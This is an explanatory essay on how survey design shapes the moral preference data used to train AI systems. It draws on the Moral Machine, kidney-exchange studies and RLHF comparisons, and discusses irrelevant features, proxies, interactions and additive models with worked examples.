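# How survey design shapes and limits the moral data used to train machines

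## How answers to moral surveys become training data

Preference elicitation means asking people for choices or ratings to infer what they value. Economists and psychologists use it to study people. In the past decade, computer scientists have also used the answers as training data. They give respondents short descriptions of moral dilemmas, fit a statistical model to the replies, and use the model to predict or make decisions in cases that nobody has judged. The questions include which of two patients should get a kidney, whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare, and which of two chatbot answers is better.

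*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives several reasons for leaving a moral decision to a computer. In a car crash, there is no time to consult anyone. A decision about one online advertisement matters too little to justify a person's attention, though all such decisions together may matter a lot. Other moral decisions involve a calculation that no human could do. These reasons don't settle which values the computer should apply. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that ethicists have not agreed on principles and proposes aggregating ordinary people's opinions instead.

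### The procedure

Researchers start with a domain, such as organ allocation, in which the same few considerations recur across cases. They then break each case into features. A feature is a property that the survey describes and varies, such as a patient's age, the number of pedestrians, or whether the pedestrians cross on a red light. Researchers write the features of each option as a list of numbers, called a feature vector.

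Researchers next collect judgments. Most of the projects below use pairwise comparisons, in which people say which of two described options should be chosen. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest a few dozen comparisons per person. A computer then uses the answers to estimate a weight for each feature, which is the number the model multiplies that feature by when it scores an option. If "number of lives saved" has a large positive weight, each extra life saved raises the score by a large amount.

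The last step is to score options that no respondent saw and pick the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues fit separate weights for each voter, then average them into one set, because consulting a million separate models would take too long in a split-second road emergency. They prove that, under their statistical assumptions, the option with the highest average score is an acceptable winner under many common voting rules, so the machine doesn't have to run a vote when it makes a decision. They reserve the method for emergencies that neither engineering nor the law has resolved.

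### Dilemmas as lists of features

*Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) describes a general way to train a machine on people's moral judgments. Researchers would take candidate features from moral philosophy and psychology, code each dilemma as a list of feature values, ask people which decision is morally correct, and train a classifier on the result. A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, here "right" and "wrong", though the proposal also allows for degrees of wrongness. For a car about to crash, natural features include the expected number of deaths and who was at fault. For a decision about who gets a kidney, they include how urgently the patient needs it and the chance that the patient's body rejects it.

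Researchers coded dilemmas as lists because software in 2017 could not handle the same dilemmas in ordinary prose. Language models now can, but researchers still use coded lists, partly because the lists let them attach a weight to each consideration and inspect it.

Conitzer and colleagues argue that a machine trained on human judgments could surpass human morality, while some critics hold that it can at best match it. Pooling many people's views may remove the mistakes peculiar to each person, and the learning algorithm may settle on a classifier that disagrees with some of the labels in its own training set. This argument works for individual mistakes, but pooling does not remove a mistake that most respondents share.

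Conitzer and colleagues also warn that the choice of representation is "extremely important", and show how a standard one, the game tree, can fail. A game tree is a diagram of possible actions and their payoffs. Suppose a runaway train will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it, in which case it will kill one other person. The two options look the same in the tree because one person dies either way, yet many people see a moral difference between letting someone die and killing someone else. They suggest marking one action as passive to restore the distinction, and expect that other additions may be necessary, for instance to record what each person deserves. Their warning is about how a dilemma is encoded for a computer, but in a survey the same problem starts earlier, with the choice of which features to show respondents and in what words, pictures or layout.

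### Cars, kidneys and chatbots

The best-known collection of moral judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported on 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Each screen shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed and two groups of one to five characters, one of which the car will kill. The user answers the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. The site has no button for treating the groups equally, which later drew criticism.

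The dilemmas vary along nine dimensions. Six concern the characters: human or pet, many or few, young or old, female or male, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. The other three concern the situation: whether the car must swerve, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. In each session of 13 dilemmas, two focus on each character dimension while the situation varies at random, and one is completely random. Excluding the completely random ones, the site can present about 26 million different dilemmas.

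Anyone could play the Moral Machine. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* reports that among the half a million users who gave their demographic details, men outnumbered women three to one and the peak age was 18. Awad and colleagues themselves say policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies prefer.

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Edmond Awad described the original purpose of the Moral Machine project as purely descriptive. He also helped create the voting system described above, which Noothigattu and colleagues trained on 18,254,285 Moral Machine comparisons from 1,303,778 people, about 14 each. Answers collected to describe people were thus used to automate decisions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses them, to represent each country as a voter with 24 weights.

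Kidney allocation is a smaller and more controlled example. In a kidney exchange, patients who each have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors, and an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that yields the most transplants. Freedman and colleagues used survey answers only to break ties between sets. They first asked 100 people online which patient attributes should or should not count. They kept the three most popular kinds and gave each two values: age 30 or 70, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values produced eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people judged every pair, for a total of 8,092 comparisons. Respondents chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and chose the patient with the opposite value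 on all three attributes in 6.4% of that patient's comparisons.

In simulations, the weighted algorithm matched about as many patients overall as the ordinary one, roughly 61.7%, but it matched patients with the best profile nearly twice as often as patients with the worst. Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a kidney study by other researchers, each participant first said which features should count, and the interviewer then built a comparison from two of them.

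Chatbot developers collect judgments in a similar form, on a much wider range of subjects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, human annotators typically compare pairs of responses (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). Developers pool the comparisons and train the chatbot on them, either directly or through a reward model, a second model that predicts which response people would prefer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, the paper by Wojtowicz and colleagues, applies the same mathematical form to kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

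### From answers to weights

The form has two parts. The first is the additive score:

v = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the value of a feature, each w is its weight, and v is the option's score. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) applies this formula to the Moral Machine by counting the characters of each type in a group, multiplying each count by a fitted weight for that type, and adding the results. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) first translates the characters into more abstract features. A female doctor adds one to "female" and one to "doctor", and a group of two old men and an old woman has a value of 3 for "old".

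The other part is the logistic choice rule, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v(A) − v(B))))

When two options have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a probability of about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95%. The rule is probabilistic because respondents disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves. Fitting the model means searching for the weights that make the respondents' answers most probable.

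Freedman and colleagues fitted an additive version of their model to the kidney survey, and the natural logarithms of its scores give the weights below. The paper's table seems to print these scores beside the wrong profiles. The weights here use the scores in order of profile number, because they fit an additive model only in that order. Patient A is 70, drank rarely and has no other major illness. Patient B is 30, drank heavily and has skin cancer in remission.

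| Feature (1 = yes, 0 = no) | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years old rather than 30 | −2.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Five drinks a day rather than one a month | −2.03 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin cancer in remission | −1.23 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | −2.42 | −3.26 |

A's score is higher by 0.84, so the estimated chance that a respondent chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.84)), or about 70%. Age has the largest single weight, but drinking and cancer together outweigh it. Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version that gives each of the eight profiles its own score instead of adding up feature weights. Under that version, the chance is about 66%.

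Such numbers may not measure amounts of moral value. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that if respondents prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it does not follow that the young patient is worth nine times as much to society, because nearly everyone could share a slight preference. Freedman and colleagues accept the point and tested how much it affects their own results. When they replaced their scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed. This is reassuring for tie-breaking, but it may not hold where a program weighs two patients against three.

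### Where information can be lost

A survey can lose information about a person's moral views through how it describes cases and which cases it includes, and the model fitted to the answers can lose more. It helps to distinguish these losses because each needs a different fix.

If a survey leaves a factor out of its scenarios, that factor cannot influence the model in its own right, however many people answer. The Moral Machine presents every character's identity and every death as certain. Awad and colleagues admit that this is technologically unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Respondents who care about the odds of survival cannot express that in their answers, and no later analysis can recover it without a survey that describes the scenarios more fully.

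A survey can also describe the right features and still leave out cases that matter. Freedman and colleagues never asked anyone to choose between two patients of one kind and three of another, so they do not let their weights decide how many people receive a kidney. The survey also doesn't show how respondents would treat a patient of 50, because every patient was 30 or 70. The remedy is to ask about more cases, but collecting more answers does not guarantee enough coverage. The Moral Machine's millions of decisions average fewer than two per possible dilemma, so a prediction about any one dilemma has to rely on answers to others.

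A fitted model can lose information that the survey answers contain. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) describes people who, when choosing between kidney patients, consider only whether a patient has any dependents, not how many. A single weight on the number of dependents cannot reproduce that rule, because it makes three dependents count three times as much as one. An additive model also cannot represent interactions, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A modeller can fix both problems without a new survey if the cases were varied enough. As Wojtowicz and colleagues note, the score has to be linear only in the features the modeller chooses, so the modeller can add a feature for "has any dependents" and fit the same answers again, but must first suspect that people use such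 a rule.

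## Choosing which features respondents see

A short description can make it surprisingly hard for respondents to ignore a feature they consider irrelevant. A patient's criminal record, for example, may influence even respondents who think it should not affect who gets a kidney, and its fitted weight may then not come out near zero. Describing a long list of features is therefore less safe than a survey designer may think.

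### Three standards of irrelevance

A feature is morally irrelevant if, by a stated standard, it should not affect the judgment. The standard can be the respondent's own view after reflection, a code that an institution has adopted, or a moral theory. A feature can be relevant by one standard and irrelevant by another.

Freedman and colleagues included alcohol in their survey as a potentially controllable behaviour that can contribute to kidney disease. A respondent might decide on reflection that a patient's past heavy drinking should not count once the patient has been treated for it. Consequentialists, who believe that only the results of a choice matter, would count past drinking only if it predicts what will happen to the new kidney. Someone who believes that people should answer for their past conduct would count it even if it predicts nothing.

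An adopted code may lead to yet another choice of features. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, the interview study by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, reports that kidney allocation policies generally aim to get the most benefit from transplants while reducing racial and socioeconomic disparities. Under such a policy, a feature that widens those disparities is suspect even if most respondents would use it.

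Even when a project sets out to learn what people value, their answers don't always match their own views about how features should affect a decision. Some of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed distrusted their own use of certain features, so they hoped a computer would be more objective. They worried, for instance, that being a parent made them favour patients with dependents. A model trained on such a person's choices would learn a weight for that feature that the person doesn't endorse.

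The designer cannot stay neutral between these standards. The Moral Machine team left out race and nationality, and an article in The Conversation said they were right to. But the team included gender, fitness and social status, and the article called the resulting preferences for women over men, the fit over the obese and executives over the homeless "troubling". These choices let respondents give weight to social status but not to race, whatever they thought. A designer can ask the public which features to include, but that means adopting the public's view as the standard.

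### Twenty interviews about kidney patients

Keswani and colleagues studied which features people endorse and how they use them. Between January and July 2024, they held online interviews with 20 US residents recruited from the general public through the research website Prolific. The interviewers explained kidney disease and dialysis, then asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new allocation rules. They said that no existing rule bound the committee, so participants did not have to treat adopted codes as a standard.

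After participants had named the features that should and should not count, the interviewers asked about any on a list of nine that they had not mentioned. Participants then thought aloud about the pair built from their own answers and two pairs that were the same for everyone. Those two pairs came from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a study in which many people had changed their answers to them over time. The profiles listed six features: years of life expected from the transplant, number of dependents, obesity, weekly work hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and past serious crimes.

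Almost all participants said without prompting that race, gender, religion and sexual orientation should not count, and almost all brought up age as something that should. Most said work hours should not count. They disagreed about the other features, or agreed for different reasons.

| Feature | Reasons for counting it | Reasons for ignoring or limiting it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Younger patients have more years to gain; older ones face more medical risk | Age discrimination; two people would lower the priority only of patients much older than the others |
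| Dependents | More people benefit from the transplant | Unfair to people without children; not a medical matter |
| Years on the waiting list | Urgency; time spent suffering on dialysis; fairness to those who have waited longest | Some counted it only past a threshold |
| Smoking and drinking | Predicts how the patient will treat the new kidney; blame for past conduct | It is in the past; the patient may have had treatment |
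| Obesity | Affects the medical outcome; may show irresponsibility | May have genetic or socioeconomic causes |
| Criminal record | Serious violent crime should lower priority | Not a medical matter; could worsen existing social bias |
| Work hours after transplant | A sign of quality of life or future contribution | Ties treatment to productivity |

Ten of the 20 participants applied a threshold or otherwise interpreted a feature in a way that a single weight per unit cannot capture. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many. One of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child loses a parent or two do. Four counted waiting time only when it reached five to ten years. The interviewers had told everyone that patients live five to ten years on dialysis on average, and participants often used that figure to set their threshold. With a different briefing,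 they might have chosen different thresholds.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that work hours should not matter, but began to treat them as a sign of quality of life while comparing two patients. Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments. All 20 judged two of the same pairs of patients; 14 chose the same patient in one pair, and 12 did in the other.

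When the interviewers described five decision strategies, most participants said that giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights came closest to their own. This partly supports additive models. But participants could say only which weights were larger, not what the numbers were, and many mixed up how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide.

The study can show that people reason in these ways, but not how common each way is. The 20 participants were not a random sample of Americans. Thirteen were women and four were men, nobody was over 53, and on average they rated themselves as quite liberal on social issues. Even with a random sample of that size, 10 out of 20 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 27% to 73%, and 4 out of 20 with about 6% to 44%. The counts also depend on what came up in conversation. Because the researchers chose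 two of the three pairs for their difficulty, participants may have seemed less certain than they would be on ordinary cases.

### When a feature is the only difference

Suppose a survey asks which of two people a car should spare, and the two differ only in fitness. A respondent who thinks fitness is irrelevant cannot answer honestly unless the survey offers a way to treat them equally. If such respondents choose at random, their answers cancel out and the model's weight on fitness stays near zero. But if most of them lean even slightly toward the fitter person, the model records this as a preference for fit people.

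People may also take a difference between cases as a hint about what the question is asking. *Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987) tested this with 48 students in Illinois. The students read about Jack, who likes carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles, and estimated the chance that he was an engineer if he had been drawn from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Students who judged only Jack gave an average of 62%. Those who had just judged another man from the same group gave 73%, so they relied more on the personal description. Those who had just judged Jack as a member of a group with 10 engineers gave 51%, closer to the 30% that the group's make-up alone would suggest. In both cases, students gave more weight to whatever had varied.

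This is indirect evidence about moral surveys, because the students estimated probabilities and the information varied from one question to the next rather than between two options. The sample was also small, with only 16 students in each of the three groups. Still, a pairwise comparison in which the options differ in only one feature gives respondents at least as strong a hint.

A designer can check for the problem by varying how much the two people differ in other ways. If 60% of respondents choose the fitter of two otherwise identical people, the logistic rule gives fitness a weight of about 0.4, and an additive model applies that weight in every comparison. Suppose 88% choose one person over another who is equally fit, because of other features. Making the preferred person fitter should raise the figure to about 92%. If it stays at 88%, respondents probably used fitness in the first pair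 only because nothing else distinguished the two people.

### When a detail seems meant to matter

In ordinary conversation, people assume that what a speaker mentions is relevant. Schwarz and colleagues argue that participants bring this assumption into experiments, where it can mislead them. In another of their experiments, 44 students in Heidelberg read a description of a man and estimated the chance that he was an engineer, again from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. The average estimate was 76% when the instructions presented the task as psychology and said that a psychologist had written the description. It was 40% when the instructions said that a computer had picked the same sentences at random from the psychologists' files.

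The pattern reversed when the instructions presented the task as statistics. Students then gave 55% for a researcher's description and 74% for the computer's selection, though a difference of that size could be chance. Schwarz and colleagues suggest that a random sample sounds trustworthy in a statistical setting. If so, a moral survey can't reliably stop people from using a detail by telling them that a computer chose it. In *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation*, Schwarz (2004) adds that experiments which present irrelevant information as if it were relevant make errors of judgment look more common than they are in natural settings. By the same reasoning, a weight for obesity might arise partly because the survey listed it.

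Irrelevant details can also weaken a judgment without favouring either option. *The Moral Dilution Effect* (2025) reports four studies in which a total of 2,535 participants judged the moral character of people who had behaved well or badly. Adding irrelevant details made the judgments less extreme, more consistently for the people who had behaved badly. If pairwise choices work the same way, extra details would shrink the weights of the features that matter. Choices would then move towards 50–50 when the designer adds a detail that respondents call irrelevant.

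Researchers disagree about why dilution happens. Igou and Bless, in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, attribute it partly to people assuming that the information they are given is relevant. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found at best weak support for that explanation. Making people more accountable for their answers may not reduce dilution. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, found that people who were accountable for their predictions showed more dilution than people who were not.

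In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers intended to test. This did not change the results, which makes it less likely that people distort their answers to please a researcher. But respondents who don't want to please anyone can still assume that a fact is relevant because the survey lists it.

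### When a feature stands in for something else

Respondents also use listed features as proxies for facts the survey omits. Eight of the 20 people in the kidney interviews used age as a sign of how long a patient would live after the transplant. Ten linked obesity to medical outcomes, and two linked it to responsibility. A few read work hours as quality of life, and two thought dependents mattered if the patient was young, because a young patient's children would probably be young too. Someone who thinks age in itself should not count can still choose the younger patient every time, and the model will give age a large weight. If a program applies that weight to a healthy 70-year-old with a long life ahead, it reaches a result the respondent would reject.

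When a survey mentions one feature, respondents may infer others. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, telling some that it was a democracy and others that it was not. In the basic version, the label changed average beliefs about all ten background facts the survey covered. People who read "democracy" were more likely to think that the country was rich, mostly white and Christian, and allied with the United States. Any difference between the groups in support for attacking the country could therefore come from those beliefs rather than from democracy itself.

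Dafoe and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Respondents know roughly which things go together in the real world, so learning about one changes what they believe about the others. Survey designers can use the model to anticipate which features respondents will treat as proxies. If two features go together in real patients, respondents will probably infer one from the other.

To detect a proxy reading, the designer can ask respondents what they assumed, such as how many years they expected each patient to live. The designer can also tell half the respondents the omitted fact. If age carries much less weight among respondents who are told each patient's life expectancy, much of its weight in the other group reflected assumptions about life expectancy. The remaining weight may reflect a concern with age itself, or age may be a proxy for another fact.

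### When a feature breaks a tie

People may use a feature only when everything else they care about is evenly balanced. One interview participant considered dependents only if the patients' expected years of life were close. Another decided that the pros and cons of two patients cancelled out, so chose the one who had waited longer. Some suggested giving features that raised fairness concerns little or no weight, or using them only as tie-breakers.

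Using dependents to settle a close case can be a considered policy, unlike a choice made only because two people differ in nothing else. It may be acceptable by the respondent's own standard. The error comes when an additive model turns the tie-breaker into a fixed weight, because many small advantages on minor features can then outweigh something the respondent always puts first.

A tie-breaker has a strong effect when the important features are equal or pull in opposite directions with similar force, and almost none when they clearly favour one patient. A survey needs both kinds of pairs to reveal this. Recording when respondents see a tie also helps. According to *Indecision Modeling* (2020), earlier kidney studies looked only at strict preferences, so they treated a choice made to break a tie like any other.

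### Leaving out a feature that matters

A short list of features can leave out something respondents care about. Eight interview participants wanted to prioritize patients who needed a kidney urgently, but none of the six features in the patient profiles measured urgency directly. Participants inferred it from years on the waiting list, which other people read as time spent suffering or as a claim to fair treatment. A single weight for waiting time would combine all these reasons. One participant said that a patient with a year to live should come before a less needy patient who had waited ten years, but a model given only their waiting times would rank them in the opposite order.

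Leaving out a feature can also make people look inconsistent. Four participants said that they needed more information to reach a firm judgment in a close case, and that it might change their answer. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who fill the gap with different assumptions at different times may give different answers to the same question. In a survey that records only the final choice, this looks like noise. An easy way to find the missing feature is to ask respondents what else they would want to know. Researchers can then show that feature to some respondents and check whether their choices change and whether the weights on the other features shift.

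### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to ask people which features should count and then write the cases, as Freedman and colleagues did. This can remove features that almost everyone rejects. But choosing features by popularity also drops those that matter greatly to only a few people, and keeps prejudices that most people share. People's answers may also change. Four of the 20 interview participants changed their minds about a feature once they had to explain their answer or apply it. Building separate comparisons for each person respects individual views, but it takes more time and makes the weights harder to combine, because different people have judged different features.

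Researchers can deal more directly with what respondents infer from a proxy by stating the facts behind it. Dafoe and colleagues tested this by giving some respondents details of the country's military strength, trade and alliances. The details reduced the differences in beliefs about those facts and closely related ones, but hardly affected beliefs about religion, race or wealth. They found the same when they repeated a study in which people judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. Telling respondents how good a worker the applicant was removed some of the differences in their assumptions, but they still assumed different things about her childhood and whether she would have another child.

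Each added fact also lengthens the description, which may tire respondents, and some combinations of facts are hard to believe. An extra fact can even strengthen the assumptions respondents make about what they aren't told. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of telling respondents that the country is in the Middle East. Democracy and religion are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole, so the word "democracy" would affect beliefs about the country's religion even more. In a kidney survey, respondents can count the same fact twice. One interview participant favoured a patient for having more expected years of life and also for having a normal weight, and therefore fewer health problems, although the estimate of years may already have taken weight into account.

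Dafoe and colleagues also tried telling respondents to think about the situation in general terms, but this did not help. They had more success with stories in which chance decides the feature of interest. In the nuclear weapons study, an assassin's bullet either killed the president and the army took over, or only wounded him and democracy survived. Because luck decided the outcome, respondents had less reason to infer anything else about the country, and their beliefs about it differed much less between the two versions. A moral survey could treat waiting time the same way, for example by saying that a clerical error delayed one patient's registration. It is hard to see how chance could decide a patient's age, and Dafoe and colleagues have the same difficulty with race. Such stories also narrow the question, since people may react to the clerical error itself.

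When a survey leaves out a feature, researchers learn nothing about how people would have used it, including whether they would have discriminated. The feature can also still affect answers through a proxy, as race may when a survey omits it but includes criminal records. Three interview participants opposed using criminal records partly because they feared making existing social biases worse.

For a feature like age, it often makes sense to combine the last two remedies by listing expected years of life and dropping age. This works for respondents who care about age only as a sign of how much a patient would benefit, but it prevents others from expressing the view that young people deserve priority simply because they are young. Two interviewees also wanted to use expected years cautiously because the estimate may be wrong, since a patient expected to live for decades could die in an unrelated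 accident.

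## Combining features: how interactions disappear

In an additive model, being a child adds the same amount to a pedestrian's score whether the pedestrian crosses on a red light or a green one. If respondents care more about age in one situation than in the other, the model averages the two effects, and its weights don't show that they differed.

### The additive fallacy

Philosophers face a version of this problem too. In 1975, James Rachels argued that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He described two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One drowns his cousin, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and stands by. Neither man seems morally worse than the other. Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot make active euthanasia worse than passive euthanasia either.

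Kagan (1988) rejected this form of argument in *The additive fallacy*. The objection, as Brown (2020) explains in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, is that such arguments covertly assume that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Without that assumption, a feature that makes no difference in one pair of cases could still matter in another. For example, killing may be worse than letting die at a patient's bedside, but not when the person who kills and the person who lets die both intend murder. A survey designer makes the same assumption by asking about two people who differ only in fitness and then using the resulting weight for fitness in every other comparison.

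Jonathan Dancy goes further and defends holism about reasons, the view that a reason in one case may be no reason in another, "or even a reason on the other side", as PhilPapers' *moral particularism* quotes him. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason at all, depending on the occasion. Dancy's opponents are atomists, who think that a reason counts in the same direction wherever it occurs. An additive model requires even more than atomism, because each feature must also count by the same amount. Someone who thinks that youth always counts in a pedestrian's favour, but counts more for some pedestrians than for others, is an atomist, yet an additive model would still misrepresent their view.

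Holism doesn't show that interactions are common in the cases a survey covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holism is only the claim that any reason could count differently in some possible case, even if some reasons never actually do. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, also objects that Dancy's examples are not ultimate reasons. A remark's funniness, for instance, might matter only because it gives pleasure, and pleasure might always count in favour. Crisp finds it hard to deny that an animal's suffering always counts against whatever causes it. Data are therefore needed to find out how often features interact in kidney allocation.

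Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularists as arguing that no finite formula captures how reasons combine. Some of Dancy's allies make this claim, which data could not easily settle. If it is true, a model with interactions may fit every surveyed case and still go wrong on a new case that involves a consideration the survey never varied.

### Restoring the sum with a finer description

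Crisp's reply suggests that better descriptions of the features could rescue additivity. In his blog post *Is value additive?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends the view that a thing's total goodness is always the sum of the goodness of its features, though he admits that the view seems unpopular in both ethics and economics.

Brown discusses an example that Graham Oddie took from Kant. On Kant's view, happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, so no single weight for happiness will do. Oddie replaces happiness with a different feature, whether people get what they deserve. With the illustrative values Brown uses, the sum then works exactly:

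| Person | Value | Points for virtue | Points for getting what they deserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtuous and happy | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Virtuous and unhappy | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vicious and unhappy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Vicious and happy | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Relabeling the cases can't always remove an interaction. Suppose that the virtuous, happy person's situation is good and the other three are equally bad. If the effects of two yes-or-no features simply add up, the values of the case with both features and the case with neither must have the same total as the values of the two cases with one feature each. However the designer relabels the cases, one of these pairs contains the good case and the other doesn't, so the totals differ and no two such features can reproduce the values.

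Brown shows that defining the parts more flexibly can make any set of values additive, and concludes that additivity then rules out nothing that matters. This may end the dispute for a philosopher, but a survey designer still has to collect enough answers to estimate a separate weight for each extra part.

### Four pedestrians

An invented example shows what an additive model does to an interaction. A car's brakes have failed, and it will kill a pedestrian unless it swerves into a wall and injures its passenger. The survey varies whether the pedestrian is a child or an adult and whether the pedestrian is crossing legally. These are the shares of respondents who would spare the pedestrian:

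| | Crossing legally | Crossing illegally |
|---|---|---|
| Child | 80% | 70% |
| Adult | 60% | 20% |
| Difference that age makes | 20 points | 50 points |

Respondents are much harder on adults who break the rules than on children who do. The effect of age is 20 points among legal crossers and 50 among illegal ones. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 30 points, and their average is 35.

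An additive model fitted to these percentages starts from the overall average of 57.5%. It adds 17.5 points for a child and subtracts 17.5 for an adult, then adds 12.5 for a legal crossing and subtracts 12.5 for an illegal one. The predictions are 87.5% for the child crossing legally, 62.5% for the child crossing illegally, 52.5% for the adult crossing legally and 27.5% for the adult crossing illegally. Each prediction is off by 7.5 points, a quarter of the interaction. Surveying more people wouldn't reduce the error, because the percentages in the table are already exact.

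Under the logistic rule, the same weight changes the percentage less near 0% or 100%, so unequal effects in percentages are not always interactions in the score. Here they are, because if age had the same weight among illegal crossers as among legal ones, 40% of respondents would spare a child crossing illegally, but 70% do.

Such an interaction doesn't prove that any individual combines features non-additively. Suppose every respondent gives a pedestrian two points for being a child and one for crossing legally, and would spare anyone whose total reaches the respondent's own cutoff. If the cutoff is zero for 20% of respondents, one for 40%, two for 10% and three for 10%, and the other 20% would spare nobody, the shares come out at exactly 80%, 70%, 60% and 20%. Everyone in this population adds the points, and the interaction appears because so many people (40%) have a cutoff of one, which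 only an adult crossing illegally fails to reach.

The best defence of additive models is that, if people do reason by adding, a model may recover the order of the four pedestrians even when it gets the percentages wrong. The fit above does put them in the right order. Knowing the order is enough to break ties, but not to weigh one pedestrian against a chance of injuring two passengers.

### The average depends on the cases asked

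Social scientists often report the results of such surveys as average marginal component effects, or AMCEs. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits the measure to Hainmueller and colleagues, who introduced it in 2014. An AMCE is the average change in the chance of being chosen when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, taken over all the combinations of other features in the survey:

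AMCE = Σ p(c) × [P(chosen with the feature, given c) − P(chosen without it, given c)]

Here c is a combination of the other features, and p(c) is the share of the survey's cases that have that combination. In the pedestrian example, the only other feature is legality. If half the cases are legal, the AMCE of being a child is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 points. If 90% are legal, it is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 points. If 10% are legal, it is 47 points. The AMCE changes only because the share of legal cases changes, since the respondents' judgments are the same in all three surveys.

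A designer who wants to know how much age matters on real streets, where perhaps 90% of pedestrians cross legally, may therefore decide to ask about 90% legal cases. This does improve an additive model's predictions for the typical case, but at the expense of the rare one:

| Pedestrian | True share | Additive fit, half of cases legal | Additive fit, 90% of cases legal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child, legal | 80% | 87.5% | 81.5% |
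| Child, illegal | 70% | 62.5% | 56.5% |
| Adult, legal | 60% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Adult, illegal | 20% | 27.5% | 33.5% |

With the realistic mix, the error falls to 1.5 points for legal crossings and rises to 13.5 for illegal ones. The model also now ranks an adult crossing legally above a child crossing illegally, although respondents would spare the child more often (70% versus 60%). Matching the mix of cases to real use is still sensible if the aim is a small average error, but it is a poor choice if mistakes are worst in the rare cases.

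An average can also hide a feature's effect completely. If being a child raised the share by 20 points among legal crossers and lowered it by 20 among illegal ones, a survey with equal numbers of each would give age an AMCE of zero, although age affected every case. *Total Variation Floodgate for Variable Importance Inference in Classification* (2023) notes for this reason that the AMCE may fail to capture some interactions. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) proposes using machine learning to test the more basic question of whether a feature matters at all. This check is useful before a designer drops a feature whose average effect is near zero. To find out where the feature matters, the designer has to compare its effects in different kinds of cases.

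The average component interaction effect is a simple measure for that comparison. *Prominence Perceptions as a Heuristic in Contexts of Low Information* (2023), a study of how voters choose between candidates, calculates it by subtracting the effect of a candidate's income among little-known candidates from its effect among prominent ones. In the pedestrian survey, this effect is the 30-point difference between the age effects.

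In a pairwise comparison, a feature's average marginal component effect (AMCE) depends on the competing options too, because the same feature weight shifts a close choice more than a lopsided one. So a survey with many lopsided pairs will produce a smaller AMCE than a survey with close ones, even if respondents follow an additive model perfectly.

The AMCE is still a valid statistic. It measures a feature's average effect across a particular mix of cases, and researchers can estimate it from the difference between two averages without assuming that the effects of features add up. It becomes misleading when a developer treats it as the feature's weight in general and builds it into a program that will handle a different mix.

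### When legality is never mentioned

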